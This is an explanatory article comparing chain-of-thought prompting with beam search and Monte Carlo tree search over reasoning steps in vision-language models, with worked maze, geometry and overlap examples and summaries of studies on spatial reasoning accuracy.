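# Tree search over visual and textual reasoning steps in vision-language models, compared with chain-of-thought prompting

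## Chain-of-thought, sampling and search on questions about images

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. It can answer a question about a picture directly, or it can first write out its reasoning as a single sequence of steps, called a chain-of-thought. In a tree search, a program has the model generate several possible next steps, rates them, and continues from the best. In some of these searches, a step can be a picture, such as a diagram with a new line drawn on it.

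Most comparisons of tree search and chain-of-thought prompting use spatial and geometric problems, whose answers depend on where things are. The survey *Multimodal Spatial Reasoning in the Large Model Era* (Zheng, Dongfang and colleagues, 2025) lists ten types of spatial reasoning, from locating objects to building models of whole scenes.

In diagram geometry problems, the model gets a figure and must find a length or an angle. For example, the question might be how far a chord of length 8 lies from the centre of a circle of radius 5. A radius to one end of the chord and a perpendicular from the centre to the chord form a right triangle with half the chord. Its hypotenuse is 5 and one leg is 4, so the distance is 3. These added lines are called auxiliary lines. *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them as its opening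 example of reasoning that a picture makes easier.

In grid navigation, the model has to find a route, such as the moves from a maze's entrance to its exit. In tiling, it has to work out whether a set of pieces can cover a shape, and how. Four L-shaped pieces of three squares each can cover a three-by-four rectangle, but if the first piece surrounds a corner square without covering it, no later piece can cover that square. Two more pieces will still fit, so the mistake may not be obvious right away. Viewpoint questions ask what a scene looks like from somewhere other than the camera. If a chair faces the camera and a lamp stands to its left in the photograph, a person sitting in the chair has the lamp on their right.

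### From an image to a line of text

A language model represents each token, a short piece of text, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. An image must also be turned into vectors before the model can use it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a typical arrangement. A vision encoder turns small square patches of the image into vectors. A second, much smaller network merges each two-by-two block of these into one visual token, a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the words of the question. The early model LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix multiplication in place of the second network.

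Vision-language models differ in how much of an image each token covers. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, so each token covers a 56-by-56-pixel square. Anthropic's Claude models use one token per 28-by-28-pixel square, and a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image uses 1,296 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide. OpenAI counts 32-by-32-pixel squares for GPT-6 Astra and bills a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image as 1,229 tokens.

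A maze wall two pixels thick fills very little of any such square, and the model has to recover it from a vector that also encodes the floor on either side. OpenAI warns that precise localization is a weakness, giving chess positions as the example, and Anthropic warns that the coordinates Claude returns are approximate. The token counts also matter because any search that draws new pictures uses that many tokens for each one.

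After the image and the question, the model writes its reply one token at a time. At each position it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u / T)}$$

The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The number $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the text so far is "the exit is to the", the word "left" scores 2, "right" scores 1, and every other token has negligible probability. At $T = 1$ the model writes "left" 73% of the time. At $T = 0.5$ that rises to 88%, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 62%. At $T = 0$, by convention, the program always takes the top-scoring token, so the same question gives the same reply.

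Methods that compare several attempts sample at a temperature above zero so that the attempts differ. No single temperature is best for every problem. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, ran small Qwen3 models on text-only reasoning problems at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, and found that the models solved some hard problems at one temperature but not at another. Users can no longer set the temperature on many of the newest models. According to *Options and Reasoning Effort*, documentation for the PHP framework Nette, Claude's newest models and OpenAI's from GPT-5.1 on reject a request that sets a temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the setting.

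### Chain-of-thought, and a wrong third move

Chain-of-thought began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each arithmetic question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the sample answer shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Models given these examples wrote out their own steps for the new question. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models tested, while models well below about 100 billion parameters gained nothing. Researchers later found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough to produce the same behaviour, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts. Developers now build this behaviour into models. Qwen3-VL, for example, comes in an ordinary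 variant and a "thinking" one.

In a 2022 control experiment, Wei and colleagues had language models write a row of dots as long as the equation needed for the problem, in place of the reasoning. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, so the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting came from the content of the steps rather than from the extra tokens alone.

In symbols, with $q$ for the question, $I$ for the image or images and $M$ for the model, Lin and colleagues write each step $s_i$ as a random draw:

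$$s_i \sim M(q, I, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

After the last step, the model gives its answer $a$. The method's main structural weakness, visible in the formula, is that every step depends on all the steps before it, including the bad ones.

A four-by-four maze has its entrance at the top left and its exit at the bottom right. A wall separates the third and fourth squares of the top row, and every other passage is open. One correct route is right, right, down, down, down, right. If the model misses the wall, it may write "right" as its third move and add that it has reached the top right corner. That sentence is now part of the context, so the model continues with down, down, down and reports that it has arrived. The last three moves are correct from the top right corner, but the route is invalid because the third move goes through the wall. The image is still in the context, but nothing in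 the procedure makes the model look at it again. The model may still notice the mistake and backtrack, as models trained for long reasoning sometimes do.

If each step in a chain of thought is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the model repairs no mistakes, a chain of $t$ steps is correct with probability $p^t$. A model that gets 95% of its moves right would therefore finish a six-move maze 74% of the time and a twenty-move maze 36% of the time.

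Accuracy can be lower than the formula predicts, because earlier mistakes may cause later ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true of larger models too, but not of models that reason at length before answering. The task had no images, so the result applies to mazes only by analogy. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested a closer case by placing wrong earlier answers before spatial reasoning questions. GPT-4.1's success on a question without the wrong answers hardly predicted its success with them (a rank correlation of 0.13), whereas for Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73. Some models seem to be much more easily misled by earlier wrong answers than others.

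### More chains

The simplest remedy is to sample $N$ complete chains from the same model at a temperature above zero, and then choose among their answers $a_1, \ldots, a_N$.

Self-consistency picks by majority vote:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$ equals 1 when chain $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $a$. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. With 40 chains per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs no trained scorer, but a program must be able to match the answers, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters.

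The vote works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that 30% of the chains are enough if the other 70% are spread over many different answers. But on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a maze has any route to the exit, all the wrong chains give the same answer, so a model that is right 30% of the time will get almost every large vote wrong. With images, all $N$ chains also start from the same visual tokens, and if those tokens don't represent a wall clearly, the chains may well all plan a route through it.

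Best-of-N replaces the vote with a scorer, a function $F$ that rates a finished chain $S$. Wan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models*, trace it to work on maths problems by Cobbe and colleagues in 2021. The program keeps the chain with the highest rating and returns its answer:

$$S^* = \arg\max_{S \in \{S_1, \ldots, S_N\}} F(S)$$

When a scorer selects among chains, a single correct chain can beat any number of wrong ones. If each chain is right 30% of the time, independently, five chains include at least one right one 83% of the time. The program picks the chain with the highest score, so it will pick a wrong one if the scorer gives the highest scores to confident, well-written mistakes.

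Lin and colleagues tested best-of-N and self-consistency on ten image tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, sampling five chains per question. With text-only reasoning, best-of-N beat a single chain on nine tasks. Self-consistency beat it on seven and did worse on the other three, including the diagram-geometry set Geometry3K, where accuracy fell from 39.6% to 37.5%. I would not rely on that drop, because every Geometry3K score in the study is a multiple of 1/48, so the difference is a single problem.

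Sampling more chains also eventually stops helping. Wu and colleagues checked Qwen3-4B's answers to competition mathematics problems against the true solutions, which amounts to best-of-N with a nearly perfect scorer. Increasing the number of chains per problem from 1,024 to 13,312 produced only a few new correct answers, all of them guesses based on invalid reasoning.

### Choosing before the chain is finished

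Both methods evaluate only complete chains. In the maze, a chain that goes wrong at move three still runs to move six before its vote is counted or the chain is rated, and its replacement starts again from the entrance. Lin and colleagues cite this waste as the reason for using tree search. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* that plain chains are flawed because errors build up and the reasoning is strictly linear, and that tree search can backtrack.

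A search program would stop after the second move and ask the model for several third moves, which might be "right" and "down". A scorer compares each partial route with the image and rates "right" low because of the wall, so the program continues from "down". The bad move never enters the surviving branch's context, so moves four to six don't build on it. This works only if the scorer detects the wall. If it misses the wall as the model did, the search will discard the good branch and keep the bad one. Programs also differ in how they choose which routes to extend. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial routes at each depth, while Monte Carlo tree search keeps returning to a growing tree and sometimes tries branches it has neglected.

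When tree search beats chain-of-thought, at least three things have usually changed at once, including the point at which choices are made. Self-consistency and best-of-N choose between finished chains, while tree search chooses at every step, which helps only if it is possible to tell a good step from a bad one before seeing where it leads.

Methods also differ in what a step may contain. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, a step could be text alone or include a new image, which the model produced by writing drawing code because most models of the time could not draw reliably themselves. Both kinds of step can be used in a single chain or a tree, so an experiment needs all four combinations to separate the effect of adding images from the effect of branching.

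Lastly, few comparisons hold the amount of computation fixed, although Wan and colleagues define the general problem as finding the procedure with the best expected result within a fixed budget. In Lin and colleagues, for example, the amount differs widely between two methods. Best-of-N sampled five chains and collected five verdicts from the scorer on each. Beam search kept four partial chains and tried four continuations of each, with five verdicts per continuation. For a five-step problem, best-of-N therefore generates 25 steps and collects 25 verdicts, while beam search generates 68 steps and collects 340 verdicts if no branch finishes early.

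## What written reasoning does to spatial questions

On many questions about where things are, models do better when they write no reasoning, so it is worth checking how good chain-of-thought is before asking whether a search beats it.

Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, ran seventeen models on thirteen sets of multiple-choice questions about position, depth, orientation and viewpoint. One prompt only asked for the correct option. The other also told the model to write out its thinking first. The paper puts the average loss from chain-of-thought at 3%. These are some of the average accuracies over the thirteen sets, in percent, including four OpenAI models that the team tested in addition to the seventeen:

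| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52 | 55.95 | −2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68 | 59.68 | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11 | 64.50 | −2.61 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39 | 61.91 | −4.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35 | 62.26 | −3.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.07 | 65.43 | −0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 65.05 | 65.55 | +0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.40 | 67.79 | +0.39 |
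| GPT-5 | 69.65 | 69.00 | −0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78 | 69.86 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.86 | 60.63 | −1.23 |

The loss from chain-of-thought is small but consistent among the open-weight models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse on eleven of the thirteen sets. It dropped most on CV-Bench 3D, which asks about depth and distance, from 83.8% to 76.1%. The figure for InternVL3.5-38B probably overstates the harm. More than half of its loss comes from two sets, and on one of them it scored 12.7%, about half of what Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets there with a blank image. Many of InternVL3.5-38B's replies may have contained no answer that the scoring program could read.

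For the GPT models, the differences are close to zero, some positive and some negative. Their written reasoning was also much shorter, at about 350 characters for GPT-5-mini against 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and Kancheti and colleagues suspect that this brevity protects them. *ThinkWise* (2026) offers some support. Two models it tested had lower average accuracy than its own method, and their replies were three to eight times longer. But both comparisons are between different models, so neither isolates the effect of length.

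Eight of the seventeen models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that their developers trained further to reason at length. Seven of the eight, using their own reasoning prompts, scored below the 62.7% that the original model reaches by answering directly, though two of those seven missed it by less than 0.2 points. Six of the eight beat the original model's chain-of-thought score of 59.7%. The extra training seems to have recovered most of the points the original model lost by writing out its reasoning, but to have added little beyond that.

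### A cave in a grey image

Kancheti and colleagues also replaced every image with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time when it answered directly and 43.4% of the time with chain-of-thought. Seven of the eight reasoning-trained models scored lower still, the lowest at 5.6%. When one of them, ViGoRL, was asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, it described a cave entrance at the bottom of the blank image, gave its pixel coordinates, and answered "below".

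ViGoRL's poor score is partly due to its prompt, which tells it to pick the most relevant option if the right answer is unclear. The two Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores are a fairer comparison, because the longer prompt adds only the instruction to think first. That instruction made the model much more likely to answer questions about a scene it could not see.

### The answer follows the sentence

The grey images show that written reasoning is not always based on the picture, but they don't show how this happens when there is something to see. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) studied this in fifteen open models and six closed ones, using questions with two possible answers. Many show two overlapping shapes and ask which is in front.

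Zhang measured what a model would answer at a given moment by appending "Answer: (" and comparing the probabilities of the option letters. Doing this straight after the question gives the direct answer, while doing it after the model has written up to 512 tokens of reasoning gives the chain-of-thought answer.

Chain-of-thought significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight open models on a pool of 2,850 questions, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised that of one by 2.5 points. Part of this effect comes from 500 drawings in which the front shape is always the larger one, so a model can answer by size alone. Without those drawings, chain-of-thought lowers the accuracy of three models and raises that of one.

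The harm comes from the content of the reasoning steps rather than their length, as the benefit did in Wei and colleagues' arithmetic tests. Zhang replaced the reasoning with equally long filler about the history of paper, ended the model's turn, and then asked for the answer. All eight models stayed within 2.3 points of their accuracy when answering directly. When the filler and the answer shared one turn, however, accuracy fell by up to 9.3 points, because the filler changed which option letter the models favoured. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points, so the models had not simply lost track of it.

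Zhang divides the failure into three stages, beginning with the sentence that states the spatial relation. Several of the models, when answering directly, rely on the rule of thumb that the lower shape in the picture is closer. Writing out the reasoning weakened reliance on this rule in all thirteen open models checked for it, which helps when the rule is misleading. But it can also weaken a model's use of good evidence, such as which shape's outline is interrupted. Qwen3-VL-32B judged overlaps correctly 96.3% of the time when answering directly and 90.3% after writing. About 70% of the false sentences placed the shape being asked about where the question suggested it was.

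The correct relation was often still present inside the network. Zhang trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity at the moment the model writes the relation. In the three models tested, the probe recovered the true depth order with 88% to 93% accuracy, even though the model had written the same claim in the cases being compared.

In the second stage, the model answers from its sentence and largely ignores the image. To measure this, Zhang let a model reason about an image, removed the concluding sentence, and kept the rest word for word. The experiment then swapped in a second image for which the opposite answer is correct. If $y$ is the correct answer for the original image, the effect of the image is

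$$E = P(\text{answer} = y \mid \text{original image}) - P(\text{answer} = y \mid \text{swapped image})$$

A model scores 100 points if it always answers correctly from the image and 0 if it ignores the image. On left-right questions about 151 photographs, each paired with its mirror image, seven open models averaged 69.6 points when answering directly and 3.4 with the written reasoning held fixed. On pairs of pasted-together photographs that differed only in which object lay on top, the average fell from 20.5 to 3.0. In 125 cases in the mirror test, the written reasoning stated a relation that was false for the original photograph, and the model never overrode it.

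As Zhang points out, a consistent reasoner should follow its own reasoning, so a low score is not a fault in itself, but it does mean that a false sentence goes uncorrected. The size of the effect also depends on how much of the conclusion the experimenter cuts. On drawn shapes, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 92.8 points when answering directly and 0.1 with its reasoning held fixed, but 24.2 under the strictest cutting rule.

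In the third stage, the model goes from the relation to the answer, and it can fail here even when the relation is true. After correctly writing that shape F is in front of shape K, a model may answer "no" to "Is K behind F?" Across the seven models, the answer was wrong on 29.5% of such reversed questions and on 2.4% of questions that repeated the written relation.

Zhang then sorted 3,014 cases in which models answered questions about overlapping shapes correctly when asked directly but incorrectly after reasoning. In 57% of cases, the reasoning ended in a false relation. In another 24%, the relation was true but the conclusion was wrong, and the rest stated no relation. The proportions varied by model. A false relation appeared in 96% of the cases for Qwen3-VL-8B, while 61% of those for Molmo-7B-D had a true relation and a wrong conclusion.

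The net effect of writing can therefore go either way. Let $D$ be a model's direct accuracy and $W$ the share of its written relations that are true. On questions for which the model writes a relation, the change in accuracy is

$$\text{chain-of-thought} - \text{direct} = (W - D) + A$$

where $A$ is whatever the model gains or loses between the relation and the answer. On photographs with depth questions, $A$ is close to zero. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, answered 76% of one such set correctly when asked directly, but only 54% of its written relations were true, and its accuracy after reasoning was 53%. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking gained 8.2 points from reasoning on a set of overlapping shapes because it wrote relations more accurately than it answered. The equation is mostly bookkeeping, but it shows that better perception in the written sentence would turn the loss into a gain.

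### Models that look again

Chain-of-thought did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the six closed models in Zhang's study: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4. Five of the six answered at least 99% of the ordinary overlap questions correctly, so Zhang made a harder set with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur and distracting shapes. On this set, written reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2%, and the other five models showed no significant change. These models often reason in hidden tokens even before a direct answer, so the comparison is between hidden reasoning alone and hidden plus visible reasoning.

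Three of the six models also used the image again after writing their reasoning. Swapping the hard image while holding each model's own reasoning fixed had an effect of 74 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 90 for GPT-6 Astra and 92 for Gemini 4 Argon, about the same as for their direct answers. The effect was 1 to 4 points for Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, as low as for the open models.

Zhang ran those last three with reasoning switched off, although HY4 occasionally reasoned anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 used hidden reasoning on every swapped image and GPT-6 Astra on nearly all of the hard ones, while Gemini 4 Argon does not report whether it used any. The difference may therefore come from the reasoning setting rather than the models. GPT-6 Astra's results without hidden reasoning are mixed. It gave the same answer to both images in each of five hard pairs, but followed the image every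 time in 59 easier pairs.

A model can also look at the image again and still misread it. In 17 of the 150 hard cases, Claude Opus 5.5 had misstated a relation in the original image. Its score on these cases was −52.9 points, meaning that swapping the image tended to move its answer the wrong way. Zhang concludes that the model detects when the picture has changed but does not correct a description that was false from the start.

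### What a search would have to get right

Suppose a blue disc covers one corner of a red hexagon, and a model is asked whether the hexagon is in front. In a similar example from Zhang, Qwen3-VL-8B gets the order right when asked directly, but when it reasons in writing, it calls the hexagon "on top" and wrongly answers yes.

A search could sample four versions of the sentence that states the spatial relation. If the model writes the correct relation only 2% of the time, all four will be false 92% of the time. Branching later in the chain won't help much, because the answer tends to follow the false sentence.

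Even if one of the four is true, the scorer has to identify it. "The hexagon overlaps the disc, so it is on top" and "The disc covers a corner of the hexagon, so the disc is on top" are equally fluent and coherent, so a scorer that reads only the text cannot tell which is true. It needs the image, which shows that the disc's edge continues where the outlines meet and the hexagon's stops. A scorer that is itself a vision-language model and reasons in writing before giving a rating could make the same mistake as the model it is checking.

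When the error is a false written relation, branching over text can help only if some branch contains the true relation and the scorer checks it against the image. Zhang measured the potential gain by replacing the first spatial claim in the reasoning with the true one and letting the model continue. With this correction, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 98.4% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for direct answers and 68.5% for ordinary chain-of-thought. Five of the six models tested beat their direct answers by 14 to 35 points. The sixth, Molmo-7B-D, scored 12 points below its direct accuracy because it often drew the wrong conclusion from the true relation. For a model like that, the scorer would also have to check the conclusion.

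Those edits use the known answer, which a real search doesn't have. Zhang also tried a version without it, which amounts to a small search with a weak scorer. After each sentence, a program checked whether the model still favoured its own direct answer. If it didn't, the program sampled up to four replacement sentences and kept the first that left the model favouring that answer. If none did, it dropped the sentence.

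In the six cases where chain-of-thought had significantly worsened results, the procedure recovered 10 to 22 points. It never significantly beat the direct answer, as one would expect when the scorer uses the direct answer as its standard, and it discarded most of the corrections that reasoning had made. It also used 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens as a plain chain. A comparison with chain-of-thought alone would have made the procedure look like a large success, so a search on questions like these needs to beat the direct answer too.

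Kancheti and colleagues suggest a stronger scorer that compares each reasoning step with the image and makes the model backtrack from false visual claims, but they did not build it. Other possible remedies are adding a new picture to the chain or training the model to recheck the image, which worked in a small trial Zhang ran on Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Questions that need more than a look

Most of the questions in these two studies are multiple-choice and test perception. Someone who sees the scene clearly can answer many of them at a glance, so written steps have little to add. Even on these questions, chain-of-thought does not always hurt performance. When Zhang tested seven open models on 767 questions about natural images, the effect of chain-of-thought ranged from −3.1 to +1.3 points, and no change was statistically significant.

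Multi-step problems may well behave differently. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought on twelve kinds of task, using fourteen models not specially trained to reason. Chain-of-thought lowered average accuracy by 4.6% at locating a described object and by 4.8% at counting, but raised it by 6.1% in mathematics, 2.9% in science and 4.9% on questions that involve several images. On logical and algorithmic puzzles, it tended to help larger models and often hurt smaller ones. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) similarly reports that when the written reasoning collapsed, performance fell much more on tasks that depend on reasoning than on perception tasks.

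According to Jin and colleagues, results in mathematics improve because most of the work is textual after a basic look at the figure. In the chord problem, for example, the model needs little more from the figure once it has read off the two lengths. Chain-of-thought prompting is therefore a stronger baseline for tree search in diagram geometry than in questions about depth order.

Perception can still limit a long chain of reasoning. Jin and colleagues split mathematics and logic problems into sub-questions and found that models were about 20 points less accurate on visual sub-questions than on purely textual ones. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found a perception error in 42 of 44 incorrect chains. Reasoning helped most on tasks whose steps the model could put into words, such as counting the colours in a scene by listing them.

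Neither Kancheti and colleagues nor Zhang tested route planning, which combines both kinds of difficulty. A model can misstate where a maze wall is, just as it can misstate the order of two shapes. It also has to keep track of its position over many moves, and it can record that position in written steps.

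## Branching: beam search and Monte Carlo tree search over reasoning steps

A tree search stores its partial lines of reasoning in a tree. The root is the question with its image. Every other node holds the question plus the steps written so far, and each edge adds one step. A node is terminal when its line of reasoning has reached an answer or hit a length limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines the parts in roughly this way. Other papers label a node with only its latest step, which makes no practical difference because the earlier steps can be read from the path back to the root.

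The width of the tree is the number of candidate next steps at each node, and the depth is the number of steps from the question to the answer. In the four-by-four maze, the entrance has two children, "right" and "down", and the shortest routes end six levels below it. A full tree of width $w$ and depth $d$ has $w^d$ terminal nodes. With five candidates per node and eight steps, that is 390,625 terminal nodes, so a search program can only build a small part of the tree. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) are two ways to choose which part to build.

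### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version of tree search for language models. It borrows the idea of problem solving as search from work that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began in the 1950s. Its main test, the Game of 24, uses no images. The player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24, so the tree is three steps deep. At each node, OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed several next equations and rated whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the best few partial solutions at each depth.

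On 100 fairly hard games in May 2023, a single chain-of-thought succeeded 4% of the time, and a majority vote over 100 chains succeeded 9% of the time. Tree search solved 45% of the games when it kept one partial solution at each depth and 74% when it kept five. About 60% of the single chains failed at the first equation.

Yao and colleagues also tested two methods that are easy to confuse with tree search. The first was best-of-N. At least one of 100 chains was correct in 49% of the games, so even a perfect scorer choosing among them would have solved fewer games than the tree did with GPT-4's own ratings. The second was a single chain that revises itself. GPT-4 wrote an answer, learned whether it was wrong, and tried again up to ten times, which solved 27% of the games. Each new attempt had all the failed ones in its context, whereas a new branch in a tree leaves out the rejected step.

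A simplified calculation shows why choosing at every step can beat choosing among whole chains. Suppose a problem takes six steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time. A single chain is then correct 12% of the time, and a set of four chains includes at least one correct chain 39% of the time. A search that samples four candidates for each step, with a scorer that always selects a correct candidate when there is one, succeeds 95% of the time. The search and the four chains each require generating 24 steps. But if the scorer picks at random, the search does no better than a single chain.

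The Game of 24 suits this approach because its steps are short and GPT-4 can often identify positions that cannot reach 24. On GSM8K, which consists of school math word problems, GPT-4 scored 86% with a single chain and 90% with a simple tree. On StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the tree raised accuracy by one percentage point.

Tree search and revision can also overlap. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which every node is a complete solution and every edge rewrites one solution into another. These systems revise answers, but they can also return to an earlier draft and revise it differently.

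### How big a step should be

Yao and colleagues suggest that a step should be small enough for the model to produce varied and promising candidates, and big enough for the scorer to judge. A single token is too small. *Deductive Beam Search* (2024) branches on whole reasoning steps because it is hard to verify whether one token follows from what came before. In the last section's example of overlapping shapes, a scorer can't check "The hexagon is" against the image, but it can check "The hexagon is in front of the disc". If one step contains the entire solution, the search becomes best-of-N.

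Sampling very short steps also tends to produce duplicates. If a program samples four maze moves from a confident model, it may get "right" four times. For short steps, Yao and colleagues therefore had the model list several different candidates in one reply. They sampled candidates independently only when each was as long as a paragraph.

Tree searches for vision-language models use steps of quite different sizes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PRM-BAS*, cut the reasoning every 30 tokens, even in the middle of a sentence, because they found that splitting at natural breaks often generalizes poorly. Their scorer can handle fragments because they trained it to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, rather than to check whether a step is true. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-CoT*, argue that fixed intervals fit badly when visual questions vary in complexity. They trained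 a model to answer in four marked stages, each of which is one step of the search: a summary of the task, a description of the relevant parts of the image, the reasoning, and the conclusion. In other systems, each step is a sub-question with its answer. When a step is a call to a program, such as one that draws a line on a diagram, the step ends when the program returns its result.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, tested the effect of step size on text-only mathematics problems by varying how many paragraphs of a solution the model wrote between scorings. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scoring every third paragraph reached about 88% on a set of 500 problems, while scoring every paragraph reached 87.5% with roughly four times the computation. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B did best on the same problems when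 every paragraph was scored, presumably because a model that often goes wrong needs to be stopped sooner. The best step size may differ for images, but by this reasoning a model that often misreads a picture would need frequent checks.

### Beam search

Beam search needs two settings: the number $K$ of candidates at each depth, and the number $b$ of lines to keep. The model that proposes steps is the policy model. In the version that *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes, the program works roughly as follows:

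1. Sample $K$ first steps from the policy model, given the question and any image.
2. Have the scorer rate each of the $K$ partial lines.
3. Keep the $b$ lines with the highest ratings and delete the others.
4. Sample $K/b$ continuations of each surviving line, which makes $K$ candidates again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all the surviving lines have reached an answer.
6. Return the answer of the finished line with the highest rating.

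The Game of 24 search was a beam search with $b = 5$. At $b = 1$, the method is greedy and keeps only the step that looks best each time. A larger $b$ lets the search keep the correct line of reasoning even when it temporarily ranks second or third.

Ordinary beam search cannot recover a candidate it has dropped, so once it drops the correct maze route, all later candidates grow from wrong ones. In Xu and colleagues' version, if no candidate at a stage scores above a threshold, the program returns to the previous stage, generates it again, and retries the current stage from there. For example, if the model has described the image badly, a new description might help where better reasoning about the old one would not.

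Hu and colleagues dealt with the same danger by starting with a wide beam and narrowing it. Early in a solution, the scorer has little information for judging candidates, and in their data the candidates also differed more in how often they led to the right answer. Keeping more candidates at that stage makes a scoring error less likely to eliminate a good one.

### Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS keeps the whole tree it has built and goes through it again and again. For each node it stores a score and the number of visits. Each iteration has four phases:

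1. **Selection.** Start at the root and repeatedly move to the child with the highest selection value, until reaching a node with no children.
2. **Expansion.** Have the policy model write several next steps from that node, and add them as children.
3. **Evaluation.** Estimate how good a new node is, either by asking a scorer or by playing the line forward to an answer.
4. **Backpropagation.** Pass the result back up the path, updating the score and visit count of every node on it.

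Many programs choose children with a rule that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, known as UCT. For a child $v$ with score $R(v)$ and $N(v)$ visits, the selection value is

$$\text{UCT}(v) = R(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(v)}}$$

The second term is a bonus that favors nodes the search has visited less often than their siblings. It shrinks each time the search visits the node and grows slowly as the search visits the siblings. The constant $c$ scales the bonus.

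Suppose the parent has 10 visits, $c = 1$, and there are three children:

| Child | Score | Visits | Bonus | Selection value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 7 | 0.57 | 1.27 |
| B | 0.55 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.62 |
| C | 0.60 | 1 | 1.52 | 2.12 |

The program chooses C, the least-tried child, although A has the best score. If the three scores did not change, it would visit B and C a total of eight times before returning to A. With $c = 0.1$, the values would be 0.76, 0.66 and 0.75, and it would choose A next. Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, a constant of 1 makes a short search spread its visits widely. The formula would divide by zero for a child with no visits, so programs usually try each child once before applying it.

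Unlike beam search, MCTS can return to a branch that at first scored badly. In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 12 iterations of MCTS generated fewer tokens than a beam of eight on text-only reasoning and were slightly more accurate. But MCTS usually takes longer, because each iteration depends on the results of earlier ones, while beam search can extend all its lines at once. In their survey, Wei and colleagues favour MCTS when intermediate scores are rare or misleading, and the simpler Tree of Thoughts methods when time is short or the scores are reliable.

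### VReST, a tree of sub-questions

*VReST* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies MCTS to a vision-language model without extra training. Each step is a text sub-question with its answer, and the image never changes. The same model, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, writes and scores the steps.

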